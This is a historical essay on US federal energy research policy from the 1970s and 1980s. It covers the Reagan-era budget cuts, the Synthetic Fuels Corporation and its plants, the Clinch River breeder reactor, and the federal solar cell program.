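Funding probably kept growing partly because the first shock had created agencies, laboratories and contractors, all with budgets to defend. Congress could also add money without panicking. In April 1978, Schlesinger told Carter that Congress was already adding energy supply projects to the 1979 budget, and that the administration would lose the lead on energy if it did nothing.

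The sense of crisis did affect what kind of research people wanted. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment complained that ERDA's fossil fuel program concentrated on new technologies that would contribute little before 1985, and wanted demonstrations of existing equipment. It also considered the federal effort on solar cells misplaced, and preferred solar water and space heating because people could use them right away.

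### Three explanations for the cuts

A loss of public concern is not enough to explain the fall in spending, because people stopped worrying after 1975 and the budget kept growing for several years. It is also hard to say when the second alarm ended, because oil was still close to its highest price when Ronald Reagan took office.

The collapse in oil prices in 1986 came too late to explain the first cuts. Five years earlier, on February 23, 1981, Energy Secretary James Edwards had told a Senate committee that the government might be needed only where markets were unlikely to deliver desirable technologies in a reasonable time.

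Prices did matter later on, even before the collapse. In an April 1985 Heritage Foundation paper, Copulos already blamed falling prices and lost urgency for the synthetic fuels program's troubles. He reported that around 1980, forecasters commonly expected oil to cost about $115 a barrel in 1990, in that year's dollars. By 1985, many expected less than $50. Synthetic fuel, at a projected $92 a barrel, would have been cheaper than oil under the first forecast but much more expensive under the second. Companies were dropping out of projects because of the oil prices they expected when the plants opened, and those expectations had changed well before 1986.

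The Reagan administration's belief in markets best explains when the cuts began and where they fell. The administration ended demonstration projects and cut applied research but protected basic science, as its view of government would suggest. Cheaper oil or fading public interest would have been a reason to cut all work connected with replacing oil.

But that view dated back to at least 1975, when Simon told Ford that continued research on unproven synthetic fuels was a better use of money than subsidies for commercial plants. He lost the argument inside the White House, and federal energy research kept growing. By 1981, people who agreed with him controlled the executive branch and were willing to go further.

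They still needed Congress, and Breetz's model plausibly explains why it went along with much of what they wanted. Legislators gain by proposing more than the president when voters are frightened, but gain much less by doing so when voters are calm. In the 1980s Congress usually gave the energy technology programs more than Reagan requested, but it never restored their funding to its former level.

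The change of government probably started the cuts and determined which programs suffered most. Cheaper oil and a calmer public then made it easy to leave the budgets low. *Why it is Difficult to Implement Industrial Policies* similarly argues that the government is unlikely to sustain a long-term effort like the synthetic fuels program without a lasting crisis or a profound change in the market.

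Breetz suggests that a crash program that fails on this scale can also discredit a promising technology and discourage later funding. Copulos, for example, cited the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's "sorry history" as proof that the government should stay out of commercializing technology altogether.

### The 1983 criteria for federal support

In February 1983 the Energy Research Advisory Board, which advised the Department of Energy, published criteria for deciding which research the government should fund. According to Dooley, the Board wanted program managers to ask whether companies were already doing similar work, whether the research was risky enough to need public money, and whether a regulator needed the results, as with nuclear safety.

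The Board judged applied research mainly by whether private companies would pay a substantial share of the cost. It trusted this test more than economic appraisals commissioned by the department or a project's sponsors, which it thought were often unreliable. The White House budget office had set a precedent around 1970, when it responded to an especially wasteful coal project by requiring industry to pay a third of the cost of new synthetic fuel pilot plants.

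The Board then applied its criteria to the department's programs. It recommended ending research on hydroelectric power and on magnetohydrodynamics, a way of generating electricity by passing hot, electrically charged gas through a magnetic field. It also recommended considerable cuts to more than half of the energy technology programs, but steady or higher funding for basic science. The report came two years after Edwards's testimony, so it can't have caused the first cuts, but it gave the administration criteria that supported them.

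Cost sharing is a sensible protection against the optimism that produced the figures of 1975 and 1979. A company that risks its own money has a reason to check whether a plant will work. But companies cut their research when oil gets cheap, as they did in the 1980s. A government that follows them will drop a technology even if it needs another ten years of work.

The test also works badly for research meant as insurance against another embargo. Copulos wanted the government out of commercial plants but favored spending modest sums to test synthetic fuel processes in case a hostile country cut off supplies. When forecasters expected oil to cost less than $50 a barrel in 1990, companies had little reason to share the cost of learning to make a substitute that would cost $92.

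## Synthetic fuels and the breeder reactor: two histories of large projects

Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to make synthetic fuel plants financially worthwhile for private companies. The companies would design, build and run the plants, and the corporation would promise federal money to cover part of the risk. In *Synthetic Fuels Corporation and National Synfuels Policy*, a briefing for Congress last revised in February 1983, Rothberg (1981) describes the corporation as functioning mainly as an investment bank.

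In the same years, the government was developing a breeder reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation lost its funding before it had helped build more than a few plants. The reactor project continued to receive money for years after the economic case for it had weakened.

### How the guarantees worked

The 1980 act ranked the kinds of help the corporation could give. Purchase agreements, price guarantees and loan guarantees came first. The corporation could make a direct loan only if those would not be enough, and joint ventures with companies came last. No single company could receive more than 15 percent of the corporation's money.

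Suppose a company builds a plant that makes 3 million barrels of synthetic oil a year, and the government guarantees it $50 a barrel. If oil sells for $30, the government pays the $20 difference, or $60 million a year. If total payments are capped at $300 million, the guarantee would last five years at that price. The government pays nothing if oil rises to $50 or more, or if the plant never runs.

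Under this contract, the government bears the risk of cheap oil and the company bears the risk of a bad plant. A loan guarantee, which is a promise to repay the lender if the borrower defaults, exposes the government to both risks. If the company had borrowed $1 billion under a federal guarantee, then defaulted and abandoned the plant as not worth keeping, the government would owe the lenders the remaining debt and could recover only what the plant was worth.

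### What happened to the $88 billion

The $88 billion was a ceiling for the corporation's planned twelve-year life. Published accounts also give several smaller sums, most of them correct for some stage of the process. Rothberg's figures, in nominal dollars, are related as follows.

| Sum | What it was |
|---|---|
| $88 billion | The most the corporation could ever receive |
| $68 billion | The part that needed further votes in Congress |
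| $20 billion | The first installment, authorized in June 1980 but still subject to appropriation |
| $17.5 billion | The most that Congress earmarked for the corporation out of a Treasury reserve |
| $14.9 billion | What the corporation had available by mid-1982 |

The last two figures differ because the $17.5 billion included $5.3 billion that Congress had given the Department of Energy for an interim program. The department had used about half of that for its own projects, so in February 1982 Reagan could transfer only $2.7 billion.

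None of these sums measures spending. Through fiscal 1982 the corporation spent $18.6 million on administration. Its two main price guarantees, for plants in California and Louisiana, capped payments at a total of $740 million, less than 1 percent of the $88 billion. The interim program made larger commitments, including a guarantee for a $1.5 billion loan. Dooley's figure of about $4 billion for synthetic fuels from 1970 to 1984 counts research spending instead, and starts ten years before the corporation existed.

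### Landsberg's diagnosis

In December 1985 Reagan signed a bill closing the corporation the following April, although the 1980 act had ruled out closing it before September 1992. In a 1986 article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, senior fellow emeritus Hans Landsberg blamed the corporation's problems on the production targets, the size of the fund and the managers' idea of their job.

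Landsberg calculated that meeting the 1987 target of 500,000 barrels a day would take ten plants producing 50,000 barrels a day each. Each plant would cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion and use about 7 million tons of coal a year, and nobody had built one yet. He thought that Congress should have made learning the goal and that a production target only distorted the effort.

Some people held this view at the time. Early in the Reagan administration, Harry Perry, a consultant at the same institute, argued in Resources for testing a variety of technologies in the smallest plants that could settle the technical questions. The results would allow a more informed decision about the other $68 billion. Landsberg and Michael Coda reported in Resources in 1983 that some people had wanted a program of "information and insurance" from the start. Opponents objected mainly that a modest program would fail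 to impress OPEC.

But the corporation's board moved away from the production target well before Congress repealed it in late 1984. According to Rothberg, the board concluded in February 1982 that the goals would be hard to meet and decided to support a wider range of technologies. That July it planned to spend up to $6 billion on coal, $3 billion on oil shale and $1 billion on tar sands and heavy oil. Rothberg thought even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement, although this was 6 to 12 percent of the target.

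By then the corporation had lost time. The new board had no quorum until October 1981, and oil prices had been falling since that spring. Landsberg and Coda thought the delay might have been lucky, because if the corporation had moved quickly, the government might have had to choose between paying off guarantees on unfinished plants and adding subsidies to finish them.

Landsberg's second complaint was that the $88 billion set the scale of the enterprise and encouraged everyone to think about output. This is probably true of the act, which paired an enormous fund with enormous targets. It explains less of what the corporation did afterward, since the corporation committed so little of the money. The unspent billions were an obvious thing to cut in a time of large deficits, and in 1984 Congress reduced the amount the corporation could commit by nearly half.

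Landsberg's third complaint was that the managers thought of themselves as investment bankers and judged applicants by their creditworthiness. GAO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's Management of Demonstration Projects Would Be Limited* (1981) partly supports him. The Department of Energy had planned to use 111 staff members at the peak of work on two coal plants, while the corporation's officials expected to assign perhaps one full-time employee to a project. But the act barred the corporation from any direct role in building or running a plant, so Congress had required much of the detachment he criticized.

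The change of agency disrupted plans for the two coal plants. Each would have processed 6,000 tons of coal a day, 120 times as much as the larger of two existing pilot plants, and made the equivalent of about 20,000 barrels of oil. West Germany and Japan had each agreed to pay a quarter of the estimated $1.4 billion cost of the West Virginia plant. In March 1981 the Reagan administration proposed to withdraw the construction money for both plants and told the sponsors to apply to the corporation if they wanted help. By June the three governments had dropped the West Virginia plant, citing its rising cost, its delays and the administration's decision to leave commercial development to the corporation.

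### The plants

Colony, the largest planned venture, was to make 45,000 barrels of oil a day from Colorado oil shale, a rock that yields oil when heated. Exxon, which owned 60 percent of it, withdrew in the spring of 1982. It said the estimated cost had more than doubled from $3.5 billion, and at that cost the oil would have had to sell for about $100 a barrel. Only Exxon's partner had federal help, so Exxon, one of the world's largest oil companies, had made the same mistake as Congress with its own money. Colony never produced oil commercially.

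Union Oil's shale plant, also in Colorado, was much smaller. The Department of Energy guaranteed a price of $42.50 a barrel for the plant's planned 10,000 barrels a day, up to a total of $400 million. The guarantee cost the government nothing as long as the plant made no oil. At the start of 1983 Landsberg and Coda thought the plant was on budget and on schedule. Three years later Landsberg reported that serious technical problems had kept it from performing.

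The corporation had more success with Cool Water in California, a plant that turned coal into gas and burned the gas to make electricity. It started up in the spring of 1984, and Landsberg thought it was working well and without undue pollution. The corporation's price guarantee of $120 million was a little less than half the plant's construction cost. The corporation gave a similar guarantee of $620 million to a coal gasification plant that Dow was building in Louisiana and expected to finish by 1987. When Landsberg was writing, Cool Water had run for less than two years and Dow's plant had not yet opened.

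### Great Plains

The Great Plains plant, near Beulah, North Dakota, was the most expensive failure for the government, but it also lasted the longest. Five energy companies built it to make gas from lignite, a low-grade coal, and the Department of Energy guaranteed their $1.5 billion loan. The process worked well enough for commercial production to begin in late 1984, but the gas cost too much.

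The sponsors wanted more help. The corporation's plan to support the price of the gas depended on the Department of Energy restructuring its loan guarantee, which the department refused to do. In 1985 the sponsors defaulted on the loan and left the project. The department became the owner of a working plant that could not compete, and in early 1986 it was looking for a buyer.

The Department of Energy sold the plant in 1988 to Dakota Gasification Company, a subsidiary of the power cooperative Basin Electric, according to the North Dakota Department of Environmental Quality. Basin Electric's *Dakota Gasification Company Products* reports that the plant can now make 13 products, including fertilizer and up to 170 million cubic feet of gas a day, and that it sold $491 million worth of them in 2025. It also captures carbon dioxide, which oil companies use to force more oil out of old fields.

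The owners have tried to sell the plant at least once. Associated Press' *North Dakota gas plant to be redeveloped for clean energy* (2021) calls it "financially troubled" and reports an agreement to sell it to two companies that planned to make hydrogen there. They expected to complete the purchase by April 2022, but Basin still owned the plant in 2025. *Transfer Application of Certificate of Corridor Compatibility and Route Permit* (Jacobson, 2026), a state filing from July, still describes Dakota Gasification as Basin's subsidiary.

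The plant has operated for four decades, which few people would have predicted in 1985. This does not show that building it was a good investment, because revenue is not profit and a new owner can run a plant profitably without earning back what the first owners lost. Taxpayers absorbed much of the cost of building the plant. It is still the only commercial-scale plant of its kind in the United States, so other companies evidently saw no reason to copy it.

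### The case for synthetic fuels as insurance

Defenders of the program can point out that it was a form of insurance, which isn't wasted just because the loss it covers never happens. Oil could have stayed at its 1981 price or gone higher, and a country that knew how to make substitutes would have been better off. The fall in oil prices therefore doesn't prove that the program was a mistake. That depends on how much protection it offered and what it cost.

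The synthetic fuels program offered almost no protection against a sudden embargo. The plants would have supplied too little fuel, and Rothberg expected each new plant to take five to seven years to reach full production and yield reliable data. Perry wrote that people generally recognized by then that the program would not quickly remedy supply interruptions.

It is more reasonable to claim that the projects offered protection against a long period of expensive oil. Great Plains and Cool Water showed that American companies could turn coal into gas on a large scale. But the country was short of gasoline and other liquid fuels, which neither plant made, and Union's shale plant had not worked reliably by 1986. The main lesson about liquid fuels was that they would cost far more than expected. Perry reported estimates of $35 to $50 a barrel for liquids from coal and warned that they would almost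 certainly rise. Exxon soon gave a much higher figure for shale oil, about $100 a barrel.

Technical knowledge also has to be maintained, as an earlier federal program showed. In 1944, Congress authorized $30 million for plants to make liquid fuel from coal and shale, and by 1949 one plant could make 200 barrels a day (Gerali 2017, *Science, Energy and Knowledge*). Federal funding stopped abruptly in 1953, and in Gerali's view the country entered the 1970s with no important advance on the old German processes.

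The second shutdown may have been less complete. Gerali analyzed 9,317 publications on synthetic fuels from 1972 to 1988 in the Department of Energy's records. He found many published after 1982–83, when historians usually say the research died out. Some of these would have reported work from earlier years, and we can't tell from a count of papers whether a company could have built a working plant in 1990. But the papers are evidence that research continued after the big projects collapsed.

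The insurance argument supports roughly the program Perry described, with a few small plants and price guarantees that cost money only if the plants ran. It does not support a target of 500,000 barrels a day, or lending any single plant as much as Great Plains received.

### Whether the failure changed later policy

Diaz Anadon and Nemet (2013), in *The US Synthetic Fuels Corporation*, draw attention to how a program's perceived failure can damage policy long afterward, whether or not the program deserves that reputation. In 1986, Landsberg was already worried that coal conversion had been discredited by association and that the government was tempted to rule out any support for it. The Department of Energy's remaining research program in the field received about $50 million that year.

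The evidence that the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's failure had a lasting effect is mixed. When Congress closed the corporation, it gave the Department of Energy $400 million for three years of work on cleaner ways of burning coal, and much larger clean coal demonstrations followed from 1988 to 1995. The failure therefore did not put Congress off large coal projects in general, although the later projects had a different aim.

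Synthetic fuels lost most of their support, but oil had also become cheap and the administration had opposed commercial subsidies from the beginning. Either of these would have been enough to keep the budget low. Isolating the effect of reputation would require a case in which oil stayed expensive and politicians still refused to try again. But in 2007, when oil prices were rising, Congress passed another crash program for alternative fuels, the biofuels mandate that Breetz studied. Congress chose a mandate over a government corporation, which might reflect a lesson from 1980 or just the interests of a different industry.

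### Clinch River

Supporters of the breeder reactor argued that the country would need breeders if nuclear power grew quickly and uranium ran short. Ordinary reactors run mainly on uranium-235, which is scarce. A breeder turns the much more common uranium-238 into plutonium, which can also serve as fuel.

*Fast Reactor Development in the United States* (Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, 2009) shows how much depended on those two conditions. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission projected about 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2008, enough to generate about four times the electricity Americans used in 2008. Actual capacity was about 100 gigawatts. Thomas Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, but the forecast was wrong whatever one's view of nuclear power.

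Officials also gave up the assumption that breeders would eventually be as cheap to build as ordinary reactors. In 1977 they estimated that breeders would always cost 25 to 75 percent more. According to a 1982 study that Cochran and colleagues cite, uranium would have to reach nearly 18 times its price at the time before the savings on fuel could make up the difference.

Clinch River was to be the demonstration plant, with an output of 350 megawatts. Its estimated cost rose with almost every new estimate. The League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor II* (1977) and its scorecards for 1981, 1982 and 1983 record the main votes on the reactor. The League opposed the project, but this shouldn't affect the accuracy of its vote counts.

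| Date | Estimated total cost | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | $699 million | |
| 1974 | $1.7 billion | |
| 1977 | $2.2 billion | House refuses, 206–196, to make industry share large overruns |
| July 1981 | $3.2 billion | House keeps the funding, 206–186 |
| December 1982 | $3.6 billion | Senate restores money the House had removed, 49–48 |
| October 1983 | More than $4 billion | Senate votes against the project, 56–40 |

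Prices more than doubled between 1972 and 1983, so the estimate nearly tripled in real terms. GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982) notes that the $3.6 billion excluded the cost of the plutonium needed to fuel the reactor.

The electric utilities had promised $257 million plus interest, and the contract required the government to pay virtually all of any cost increase. This weakened the protection that cost sharing is supposed to provide. A company that pays a fixed amount has reason to ask whether a project is worth starting, but little reason to object when the price triples. The amendment that failed in 1977 would have made industry pay at least half of any overrun once the cost passed $2.5 billion.

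Carter tried to stop the project that year. India had tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 using plutonium it had separated with American help, and he did not want to encourage a trade in plutonium. According to GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979), he also argued that the country had less need for breeders and that the design was obsolete. He suspended licensing, but Congress kept funding the reactor. Without permission to build, the project ordered components and stored them. It had spent more than $1 billion by July 1981 without starting construction.

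Reagan restarted licensing of the Clinch River reactor in 1981, while his administration was withdrawing money from other large demonstrations. His budget director, David Stockman, had opposed the reactor on economic grounds as a member of Congress. If belief in markets alone had guided the administration's cuts, Clinch River should have been among the first projects it cut.

GAO's *Termination Cost of the Clinch Breeder Reactor Plant Project* (1981) reports an official estimate that canceling the reactor would cost $248 million to $422 million. Finishing it would have cost roughly another $2 billion, by an estimate from the same year, so the money already spent was a poor reason to continue.

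### Why spending in many districts protects a project

*The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and Banks, 1991) examines six federal attempts to develop commercial technology: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. "Pork barrel" is American slang for public spending that legislators direct to their own districts. In an interview about the book, Michaud's *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, Cohen calls the satellites worthwhile and the solar program a technical success. She says the other four failed.

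Her test of failure is fair. She asks whether the government changed course once it had learned that the technology probably wouldn't work. She doesn't count a project as a failure just because it never paid off commercially, since the point of an experiment is to find out whether the technology works. In her view, the case for an early breeder industry had disappeared by 1975, but the government spent eight more years trying to build Clinch River.

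A simplified example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose a reactor needs another $1 billion and will be worth nothing when it is finished. Taxpayers in each of the 435 congressional districts pay about $2.3 million. The managers spread the contracts evenly over 250 districts, so each receives $4 million. If representatives count that spending as a gain, 250 of them, a majority, come out ahead by voting for a worthless reactor. If the same $1 billion were spent in a single district, the other 434 would be worse off.

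Cohen says that Clinch River's work was "subcontracted all over the country". GAO's *Analysis of Studies on Alternative Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983) shows that the private contribution stayed fixed as the budget grew, which is why the contractors had so much to gain from federal money. Legislators can also trade votes directly. Henry Sokolski's *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (2019) says that a majority of House members had received money for public works in their districts in return for supporting the reactor. Sokolski worked in the Senate to kill the project, so he knew the politics well but was hardly neutral. He also recalls cost projections 20 times the original, far more than GAO's figures show.

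These incentives take effect mainly after a project has started. *The Political Economy of Government Programs to Promote New Technology* (1983), a conference paper that set out the argument before the book, finds that legislators are not especially attracted to such projects as a way of distributing money. Once a project is under way, however, politicians have reasons to hurry through the research, begin the demonstration and continue even after they know it isn't worth the cost. They also tend to replace the original commercial goal with a new one. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinch River* (September 1982) complained that the debate had turned to national pride and symbolism.

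Cohen says that the government also cut smaller studies of breeder technology to cover the reactor's growing cost, although those studies might have been more useful if the country ever wanted breeders. Scientists noticed that small projects tended not to last. She says the way to get stable funding was to make a project "big enough that it becomes a monster in its own right".

The Synthetic Fuels Corporation had little of this protection. Most of its proposed plants never got as far as hiring contractors, and price guarantees paid nothing during construction. The guarantees limited the government's losses, but they also meant that fewer people would miss the program. When Congress took back the money, it mostly canceled promises, and few districts had jobs to lose.

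*Governmental Failures in Evaluating Programs* (Glazer and Hassin, 1994) offers a more charitable explanation for continuing a doubtful program. In its model, a government starts a program, sees an unreliable sign of whether it is working, and decides whether to continue. Companies invest more if they expect the program to last. A government that quits at every bad sign will discourage the investment the program needs to succeed, so it may do better to commit to continuing even when it thinks the program has probably failed.

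This could apply to synthetic fuels, where companies had to judge whether federal support would last as long as it took to build a plant. It fits Clinch River much less well. The utilities' contribution was already fixed, and the bad news was about uranium supply and electricity demand, which greater confidence in the government would not have changed.

### How Congress finally stopped the reactor

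In December 1982 Congress told the Department of Energy to seek more private money for the Clinch River breeder reactor. GAO's *Private Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983) puts spending up to September 1983 at $1.66 billion, with another $2.5 billion needed to finish. The department proposed a partnership with private investors, who could earn up to 37 percent from tax relief alone, according to a Congressional Budget Office finding cited in the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power's *Clinch River* (1983). The public would still have paid much of the cost through lower tax revenue.

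By then the reactor had lost many of its conservative supporters. Sokolski says he helped turn the Heritage Foundation against it by pointing out that it was an expensive public works project in the home state of Howard Baker, the moderate Senate Republican leader whom the foundation disliked. He may exaggerate his part, but *Perils of Clinch River* (1982) also describes conservative groups joining the reactor's old opponents. Sokolski also says that a government film showing hot sodium, the reactor's coolant, making concrete explode lost the reactor several votes. Congress ended the funding in October 1983.

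The pork-barrel theory explains why the Clinch River reactor survived so long better than it explains why Congress finally stopped it. The 1983 conference paper used Clinch River as an example of a project that politicians would keep going, only a month before Congress ended it. Contracts in many districts made the reactor hard to cancel, but they could not protect it once its cost had turned part of its coalition against it.

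### How far the cases generalize

Scholars tend to study large and notorious projects, so the corporation and the reactor are not typical of energy research. The six cases in *The Technology Pork Barrel* are all attempts to commercialize a technology, so we can learn little from them about laboratory work. Even among those six, contracts did not always protect a project. Congress refused to fund the supersonic airliner in 1971, well before it could become a drawn-out project like Clinch River.

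GAO found that ten demonstration projects had ended because of the Reagan administration's policy, and those projects had contractors and home districts too. Clinch River survived that policy for more than two years, but the Senate majority leader also supported it, and two cases are too few to separate his influence from that of the subcontracts.

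## The federal solar program and the cuts of 1981–82

Federal solar research grew from almost nothing before the embargo to a $576 million budget in fiscal 1981, which also paid for work on wind turbines and fuel from crops. President Carter wanted solar energy to supply 20 percent of the country's needs by 2000. In July 1981, The Christian Science Monitor's *Will solar research survive new cutbacks?* reported that some experts thought this would take $5 billion a year, which Carter had been unwilling to spend.

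About $160 million of the 1981 budget was for solar cells, which turn light directly into electricity. A photovoltaic module is a panel of these cells. Manufacturers price modules per watt of peak output, the most power a module can produce in strong sunlight.

### Plans for cheap solar cells

Bell Laboratories made the first practical solar cells in the 1950s, and the space program used them to power satellites. In 1975 the cells cost about a hundred times too much for widespread use on the ground. According to *Electricity from Photovoltaic Solar Cells* (Callaghan and McDonald, 1986), the federal effort to make them cheaper grew out of a conference that the National Science Foundation held in Cherry Hill, New Jersey, in October 1973. The conference opened six days after the Arab embargo began, so the foundation must have planned it earlier. Researchers there recommended spending $295 million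 over ten years to bring the price down to 50 cents a watt.

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the work for the government, started what became the Flat-Plate Solar Array Project in January 1975. The project aimed to develop the technology for a 50-cent module by 1985. The module was also supposed to last 20 years and turn at least 10 percent of the energy in sunlight into electricity. Most of the project's money went to companies and universities, through 256 contracts with 103 institutions. The laboratory paid for competing methods at each stage, from purifying silicon to sealing the finished module, and dropped the less promising ones.

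Congress set more ambitious goals in the Solar Photovoltaic Energy Research, Development, and Demonstration Act of November 1978 and planned to spend $1.5 billion over ten years. By fiscal 1988, a complete installed system was to cost $1 a watt, or $1.40 in 1980 dollars. Annual production was to double every year until it reached 2,000 megawatts.

The production goal was unrealistic from the start. GAO's *Probable Impacts Of Budget Reductions On The Development And Use Of Photovoltaic* (1982) cites a Department of Energy analysis from February 1980 that put the chance of reaching the goal with $1.5 billion at less than 5 percent. Success would have required about $5 billion, including $3.8 billion to buy systems or subsidize buyers until the price became competitive. American companies made about 5 megawatts of modules in 1981 but needed to make 16 to stay on course.

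From fiscal 1979 through 1981, Congress had provided the program with $406 million, or 93 percent of what the department thought the act required.

### How the block purchases worked

The laboratory bought modules from industry in five rounds, which it called blocks. *Electricity from Photovoltaic Solar Cells* (Ross and Smokler, 1986), a volume of the project's final report, describes the procedure. For each block, the laboratory wrote a specification, invited companies to compete, and gave contracts to several at once. Each company designed a module and made ten copies for testing. When a module failed, the laboratory's engineers traced the cause, and the company changed its design or manufacturing process and made ten more. The laboratory used the results to write a stricter specification for the next round.

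The engineers heated and chilled the modules repeatedly, soaked them in hot, humid air, bent them back and forth, twisted their mountings and fired hail at them. They also checked whether a faulty cell would overheat. Modules that passed went to 16 test sites, from Alaska to the Panama Canal Zone, and to working installations. Over the whole project, the laboratory recorded about 1,200 failures or design problems and analyzed more than 400 of them in depth.

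| Block | Amount bought | Typical module efficiency | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (1975–76) | 54 kilowatts | 5.8% | Existing designs, with only temperature and humidity tests |
| II (1976–77) | 127 kilowatts | 6.7% | Designs made to the laboratory's specification; backup wiring between cells |
| III (1978–79) | 259 kilowatts | 7.4% | Similar specification, with larger orders |
| IV (1980–81) | 26 kilowatts | 9.1% | Prototypes of new designs, with harsher tests |
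| V (1981–85) | Small quantities | 10.6% | Larger modules and the strictest tests |

Most of the gain in efficiency came from improving the modules rather than the cells. In typical modules, cell efficiency rose only from 10.8 to 12.3 percent. Early modules used round cells that covered just over half of the panel, while later ones used nearly square cells that covered almost 90 percent of it.

The first block equaled more than half of all the modules American companies made for use on Earth in 1975, but the third equaled only about a tenth of what they made in 1978 and 1979. The later blocks were therefore too small to have lowered prices mainly through order size. They were more useful for showing companies why their modules broke. Other federal programs were bigger customers, and one market research firm expected the government to buy more than a third of all photovoltaic systems in 1980.

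The project also addressed the lack of suitable electrical codes for solar modules, which no single company had much reason to fix. Existing codes didn't suit modules because nobody can switch a module off in daylight and it produces too little current to blow a fuse. The laboratory hired Underwriters Laboratories, a safety testing organization, to work out suitable rules, and its work led to a new article in the 1984 National Electrical Code.

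### What the project achieved

Callaghan and McDonald report that the price of modules fell from $75 a watt to $5 over the life of the project, in 1985 dollars. Much of the drop came early. The average price was $43 in the 1976 purchase and $20 by the end of 1977, a year before Congress passed the photovoltaics act. In 1983 a utility in Sacramento paid $5.65 a watt for one megawatt of modules. That order was nearly four times the size of the whole third block, which may explain some of the later drop.

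The project missed its price goal, which inflation had raised from 50 cents to $1.07 a watt by 1985. Callaghan and McDonald call the goal "very nearly met", but they rely on their own estimate that a plant making 25 megawatts a year with the best available methods could charge $1.45 a watt. Nobody had built such a plant, and the entire American industry was making about 8 megawatts a year at the time.

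They also say that efficiency rose from about 5 percent to more than 15 percent, but the higher figure is for an experimental module. The modules the project bought and tested in 1984 had efficiencies of about 8 to 11 percent, still roughly double the starting point.

The improvement in reliability is easier to believe, because manufacturers backed it with warranties. In 1975 a typical module lasted between six months and three years, and no company offered a warranty. A decade later the major manufacturers guaranteed their modules for ten years.

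The project did this with about half the money the Cherry Hill conference had recommended. Its budget peaked in real terms in fiscal 1977 and had fallen by almost a third by 1981, before the Reagan cuts took effect. The Carter administration was spending more on solar cells overall, but the project's share of that money fell from about a third in 1979 to a fifth in 1980.

### The cuts

The Reagan administration asked Congress to cut the solar budget from $576 million to $193 million in fiscal 1982. It wanted to end research on extracting heat from the ocean and to cut funding by 76 percent for both wind turbines and passive solar buildings, which use windows and heat-storing materials to keep warm. Funding would fall by 70 percent for solar heating collectors, 60 percent for solar cells and 52 percent for alcohol fuels.

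*Reagan's Solar Policy*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report television debate from July 7, 1981, mentions early moves in the House and Senate to restore the total to as much as $300 million. Congress gave the photovoltaic (solar cell) program somewhat more than the administration had requested, but a general budget reduction left it with $74 million for fiscal 1982, less than half of the $160 million originally appropriated for 1981.

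The Department of Energy stopped helping companies bring photovoltaic systems to market and ended its work on system parts other than the modules. It kept only three field experiments. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the flat-plate project's budget fell from $28.6 million to $16.7 million in a year, and the laboratory closed 12 of its 16 test sites. In December 1981 the department dropped the goal of making modules ready for commercial production, and by the following October it had removed the project's other specific targets.

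The administration did this without asking Congress to repeal any solar law. In *Solar Energy and the Reagan Administration*, a Congressional Research Service brief updated to July 1982, Moore (1981) notes that the cuts appeared to conflict with laws still in force, including the 1978 act. But Congress could leave the goals in place and not appropriate the money.

Four regional centers that helped commercialize solar technology closed more abruptly. On Christmas Eve 1981 the department told them their contracts would end in four days, although a Senate report had earmarked $10 million for them. One center obtained a temporary restraining order, and a senator reportedly intervened for another. The department kept all four open for a few more months, then ordered them to stop work by the end of May.

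### The Solar Energy Research Institute

Congress provided for a national solar laboratory in 1974, and the Solar Energy Research Institute opened in Golden, Colorado, in July 1977. Denis Hayes, who had organized the first Earth Day, became its director in 1979. The institute did laboratory research but also tried to get existing technology into use. Hayes described a program that spent about $100,000 teaching a dozen local builders to construct solar houses. He said the houses used a tenth as much energy as the average Colorado house and cost 3 to 5 percent more to build.

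The institute is now the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), whose *Laboratory History* describes a much deeper cut than newspapers did at the time. The other figures come from two 1981 articles in The Christian Science Monitor: the July article and *Solar research facility gets new lease on life*, from November.

| Source | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| The Christian Science Monitor, July 1981 | $135 million, planned by Carter for fiscal 1982 | $50 million; about a third of the staff to go |
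| The Christian Science Monitor, November 1981 | $103 million and 970 staff in 1980 | $50 million and 650 staff |
| NREL | $130 million and nearly 1,000 staff in 1980 | Less than $30 million and 450 staff in 1981 |

The two articles give the same budget for the institute after the first cut, but one compares it with Carter's plan for 1982 and the other with the 1980 budget. NREL probably combined the first cut with later ones, since the remaining employees were expecting further reductions in November 1981. This doesn't explain why its figure for the 1980 budget is $27 million higher than the newspaper's. One of the two figures may include money that the other leaves out.

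NREL also says that Hayes resigned in 1981, but Hayes said on television that July that he had been fired, and both articles agree with him. On June 24 he had accused Energy Secretary James Edwards of declaring "open war on solar energy". He thought that Edwards knew little about energy and depended on advisers from the old Atomic Energy Commission, and that these advisers were taking revenge for Carter's treatment of nuclear power. By his account, the new budget raised spending on nuclear power by 36 percent and gave the Clinch River reactor more money than all renewable energy combined.

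Hayes had just lost his job and admitted that he was guessing at motives, but Clinch River was an exception to the administration's market policy.

### The case for the cuts

The administration expected rising energy prices, deregulation and an economic recovery to create a market for solar energy, so that companies could take over everything except long-term research. In February 1981 Edwards told Congress that the cuts would have little effect on how much solar energy people used.

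Even people in the solar business thought some federal programs had done harm. Paul Cronin, who ran a company that made solar heating units and was president of the industry's trade association, described a program that offered homeowners in ten states $500 toward a solar water heater. The government took a year and a half to pay out any money, and people stopped buying heaters while they waited for the grant. Cronin said complying with the rules then cost each buyer at least $1,200. He expected the cuts to help companies like his, although his association had predicted that the cuts would cause the industry to collapse.

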